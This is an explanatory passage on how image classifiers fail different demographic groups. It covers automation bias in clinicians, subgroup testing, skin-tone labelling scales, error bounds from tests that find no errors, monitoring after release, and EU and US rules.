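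A machine's answer can also influence an expert's judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
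|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They may have come to trust the system because its first suggestions were correct. Users can come to trust a classifier that works well for most people in the same way. In the earlier example, with error rates of 2% for group A and 20% for group B, a reviewer would see one mistake in about 34 pictures and might stop looking for mistakes before the next picture from group B arrived.

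In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how model errors that follow a pattern affect clinicians' diagnoses. The 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure, and their accuracy without help was 73.0%. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could have been due to chance.

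Good advice can also widen the gap in users' accuracy between light and dark skin, even when the classifier is equally accurate on both. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photos. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a classifier designed to be fair across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third, but the gap grew among the primary-care doctors.

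Review works better when the person judges independently of the software. Phillips and colleagues (2018) found in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces independently, so neither one's mistakes could influence the other. An operator who receives a ranked list from the software sees its output before forming an opinion.

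People can also catch a machine's errors when they have information it lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-protection hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call and on case records. For a police officer with a face match, the equivalent would be evidence of where the person was at the time of the crime, since a second look at the same two photos adds little information.

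## How can developers find such failures before users do?

Developers can look for such failures before release by testing the system on pictures of each group and comparing the error rates. Outsiders ran many of the best-known tests of this kind, including Gender Shades, on products already on sale. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that developers have some advantages over outsiders, because they can run the tests before anyone uses the product and can examine its parts separately.

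### Choosing the groups

A developer first has to decide how to group people. Social categories such as race affect how others treat a person, but nobody can reliably identify them from a photograph, and Barocas and colleagues warn that guessing can be stigmatizing as well as inaccurate. Asking people is better, if the developer can reach them. Visible properties such as skin tone are closer to what the classifier receives, but a result for dark skin may not hold for Black people as a group, because their skin tones vary widely.

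Combinations of properties matter too, since the services in Gender Shades did worst on darker-skinned women. But groups shrink quickly as properties are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 patients with diabetes, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 members. Analysts often drop small groups or merge them into "other", so any problem specific to them goes unreported.

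Herlihy and colleagues propose estimating a small group's results partly from those of related groups. Their method starts from an overall average and adds an adjustment for each property and each combination of properties. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data clearly support larger ones. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 would draw on results for other women over 80 and other Hispanic patients. The method was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's average separately, especially for small groups. But if the model being tested failed only on those six women, the penalty would pull their estimate towards the better results of related groups.

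Testing many groups also produces gaps by chance. If a model works equally well for all 32 groups and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox for such tests, uses a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. With 32 groups, the clearest gap would count only if chance produced such a gap less than 0.16% of the time, instead of 5%. This correction also makes real gaps in small groups easier to miss.

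A gap can also appear under one measure but not another. Sutariya and Petersen trained a chest X-ray classifier and compared its results by race. The rate at which it wrongly reported "no finding" for patients with a disease differed significantly between groups, but AUROC, which does not depend on a decision threshold, did not.

The test pictures should also vary as real ones do. Barocas and colleagues note that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test with only well-lit pictures would miss that gap.

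A gap in accuracy between groups does not always mean that a better model is possible. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even the best possible model for every group will usually perform better on some groups than on others, because their data differ. For example, one group of patients may have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on a scan. Comparing patients at the same stage would show whether this explains the gap, but even if it does, the other group would still receive more wrong answers.

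### Recording skin tone

Gender Shades used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The scale runs from type I, very fair skin that always burns, to type VI, deeply pigmented skin that never burns (*Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, 2025). It originally had four types, and its creator later added the two darkest. Critics still consider it skewed towards light skin (Schumann, Olanubi et al., *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, 2023). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites research in which people, particularly those with darker skin, found it less inclusive than other scales. The scale also does not capture differences in hue.

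The sociologist Ellis Monk created the Monk scale, which has ten tones and describes only how skin looks. Its finer steps make it harder for people to agree. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three people label photos of 1,000 individuals. On average, a pair of annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of the individuals and came within one tone of each other for 88%.

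Errors in labelling skin tone can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 20% on dark skin and 2% on light skin, but a fifth of the pictures in each test group belong in the other. The measured rates would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% and 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, so the measured gap would be about 11 points instead of 18. Labels that are off by one tone matter less if the developer compares tones far apart on the scale, but this leaves fewer pictures to test.

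Software can measure skin colour from the pixels instead, often with the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

Here L is lightness and b is the position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45°. If dimmer light lowers L to 50, the angle falls to 0°, as if the person had much darker skin. The formula also ignores the difference between red and green, and Matias and colleagues say this omission causes systematic errors.

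People can allow for lighting better than this formula can, but where they live seems to influence their answers. Schumann and colleagues asked photographers in India and the United States to label the same pictures. For one person pictured, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans tones 5 to 7. A larger experiment with trained annotators in five countries also found regional differences, but the median of all their answers was within one tone of Monk's own label for 94.7% of the people pictured. The researchers therefore recommend ten ratings for a difficult image instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions.

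*Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that annotators may agree less about patches of skin shown without a face. Dermatology datasets contain many such pictures.

### Pictures that people agreed to provide

Test pictures of people raise a question of consent. Buolamwini and Gebru collected their test portraits from parliamentary websites, and many other datasets consist of photos that researchers copied from the web without asking the people in them. Even the creators of Dollar Street, who did obtain consent, did not tell people that the pictures were for developing AI, according to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025).

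Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built FHIBE, a test set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories who had agreed to this use of their images. Participants reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, and typically received about 12 times the local minimum wage. They can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment.

Even in this collection, combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of only nine images each. A larger collection would cost more and require more people from small groups to take part.

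A datasheet records how a dataset was made and what its limits are, so that others can judge whether it suits their test. Sony's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. A developer who needs to know how a system works for people in China would therefore need another dataset. The terms also forbid training on the images, except for methods that detect or reduce bias, so a developer who finds a gap usually needs other images to close it.

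A model card describes a trained model's intended uses and reports its test results, ideally for each group. Barocas and colleagues suggest that such documents may lead more developers to publish their own tests.

### What a test without errors shows

The worst mistakes may be so rare that a good test finds none. The 3/n limit on the error rate after such a test comes from a short calculation. Suppose a classifier's true error rate for a group is p, and we test it on n independent, randomly chosen pictures of that group. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

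(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for samples larger than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

According to Google's 2024 announcement *Ask Photos*, users uploaded more than 6 billion photos to Google Photos every day. If 1% of them showed people from a particular group, that would be 60 million photos a day. The table shows how many errors could still occur after a test that found none.

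| Test pictures, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Possible errors per day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 17 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 180,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 18,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 60 |

The first row corresponds to the typical combined group in FHIBE and uses the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few pictures. The figures are upper limits on the number of errors, and the true number could be zero.

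Few developers could check the 3 million pictures in the last row through ordinary testing. At five seconds per picture, one person would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to check that many for a single group. The pictures would also have to be independent, so thousands of photos of a few volunteers would provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Searching for the most harmful mistakes

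Developers can also list the most harmful confusions, such as labeling a person as an animal or a criminal, and search for those. They need only a large collection of photos known to show people. A program can run the classifier on all of them and pick out those that receive a label on the list, so nobody has to check the rest. Sorting the photos by the probability the classifier assigns to "gorilla" would also reveal near misses, where that probability was high but another label came first.

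Developers can find these failures most easily by testing the classifier on photos likely to cause them. Zunger's explanation of the 2015 error suggests testing photos with dark skin in poor light, obscured faces or low resolution. Suppose the error occurs in one of 100,000 ordinary photos of people from a particular group, but in one of 1,000 photos chosen for these conditions. Developers who test 10,000 ordinary photos have about a 10% chance of finding an error, while those who test 10,000 of the chosen photos will almost certainly find one.

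If a targeted search finds no errors, the developer cannot apply the 3/n bound to ordinary use, because the test pictures are not a random sample of what users upload. The search can also find only the confusions that someone thought to test. Developers therefore need random samples to estimate how often errors occur, and targeted searches to find errors too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size.

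### Watching for problems after release

The mix of users, cameras and subjects can change after a system has passed its tests. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the assumptions made during development still hold and planning how to respond to alarms.

Kundu and colleagues tried this on their breast X-ray classifier with a method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum chart. After each batch of mammograms, the chart updates a running total:

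Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k)

Here mᵢ is the classifier's sensitivity on batch i, the share of suspicious or malignant mammograms it finds. The usual sensitivity is μ, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total stays near zero while results are normal, and an alarm sounds if it falls below the limit −h.

Suppose the usual sensitivity is 68%, the allowance is 6 points and the limit is −20 points. If sensitivity drops to 54% and stays there, each batch lowers the total by 14 − 6 = 8 points. The total reaches −8, −16 and then −24, so the alarm sounds after the third batch. A larger allowance or a lower limit would cause fewer false alarms but delay the alarm when sensitivity does drop.

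The researchers simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms by resampling their dataset. From the 101st batch onwards, they increased one group's share by 30 percentage points. When the added patients were Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, the chart detected the change after one batch and gave one false alarm. For patients aged 80 or over, it took two batches and gave four false alarms.

The delays were short partly because the change was so large. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders' share of the mammograms rose from 0.8% to about 31%. The chart also tracked sensitivity for all patients together. If the mix stayed the same but the classifier began to miss every suspicious or malignant case in this group, overall sensitivity would fall by less than one percentage point, because the group supplied only 67 of the 7,346 such mammograms. The study's allowance was 6 points, so the chart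 would probably not detect the failure.

A separate chart for the group would solve that problem but respond slowly. At the original proportions, a batch of 1,000 mammograms contains on average only 0.3 suspicious or malignant ones from Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Collecting 30 would take almost 100 batches. Kundu and colleagues' estimate of the classifier's sensitivity for this group was also unreliable because they had so few of these mammograms.

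Measuring sensitivity also requires correct labels, which in this study came from radiologists' ratings. A photo service rarely has such labels. Google says that people will not review users' personal data in Ask Photos except in rare cases to address abuse or harm, so its staff cannot simply label a sample of private pictures.

Even without labels, software can monitor the photos, for example by tracking their brightness, the classifier's average confidence or the share that an OOD detector flags. Separate alarms for each group can help here too. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of photos, and its rate jumps to 25% for a group that supplies 1% of photos. The overall rate rises only to 5.2%, and in a sample of 10,000 photos, chance alone often causes a change of that size. Among the group's own 100 photos, however, the number flagged would rise from about 5 to about 25, which chance would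 rarely cause.

An alarm for changes in a group's photos works only if the service knows which photos show the group, and it cannot show whether accuracy has fallen. New cameras, for example, might change the pictures without causing errors. The alarm also misses confident mistakes that a classifier has always made on a group, because nothing has changed. User reports can reveal such mistakes, but only if the product accepts them, which Apple Photos did not in William Damien's case.

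### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The data must suit the people the system is meant to be used on and, where relevant, the places they live. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act sets no minimum number of images per group and no maximum difference in error rates, so developers have to justify what counts as sufficient.

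The high-risk category includes face recognition that identifies people at a distance, systems that infer sensitive traits from faces or bodies, and emotion recognition. It does not include software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as a phone's face unlock. Medical image classifiers are high-risk if they need an outside body's approval as medical devices.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

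In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical image classifiers before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, recommends that developers use data that reflect the intended patients, report performance for subgroups, and describe how they will monitor the device after release. It also includes an example model card. Final guidance from December 2024 explains how companies can get advance approval for certain changes, such as retraining. Companies don't have to follow FDA guidance, but it shows what the agency's reviewers expect.

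An app that tags animals, objects and scenes in private photos would probably fall outside both sets of rules. It is not a medical device, and the AI Act does not list photo tagging as high-risk, although it could cover a feature that sorted people by inferred ethnicity. Article 10 would probably not apply to an app that repeated the 2015 error, even after the postponed dates. General discrimination law, such as the UK's Equality Act, may still apply.
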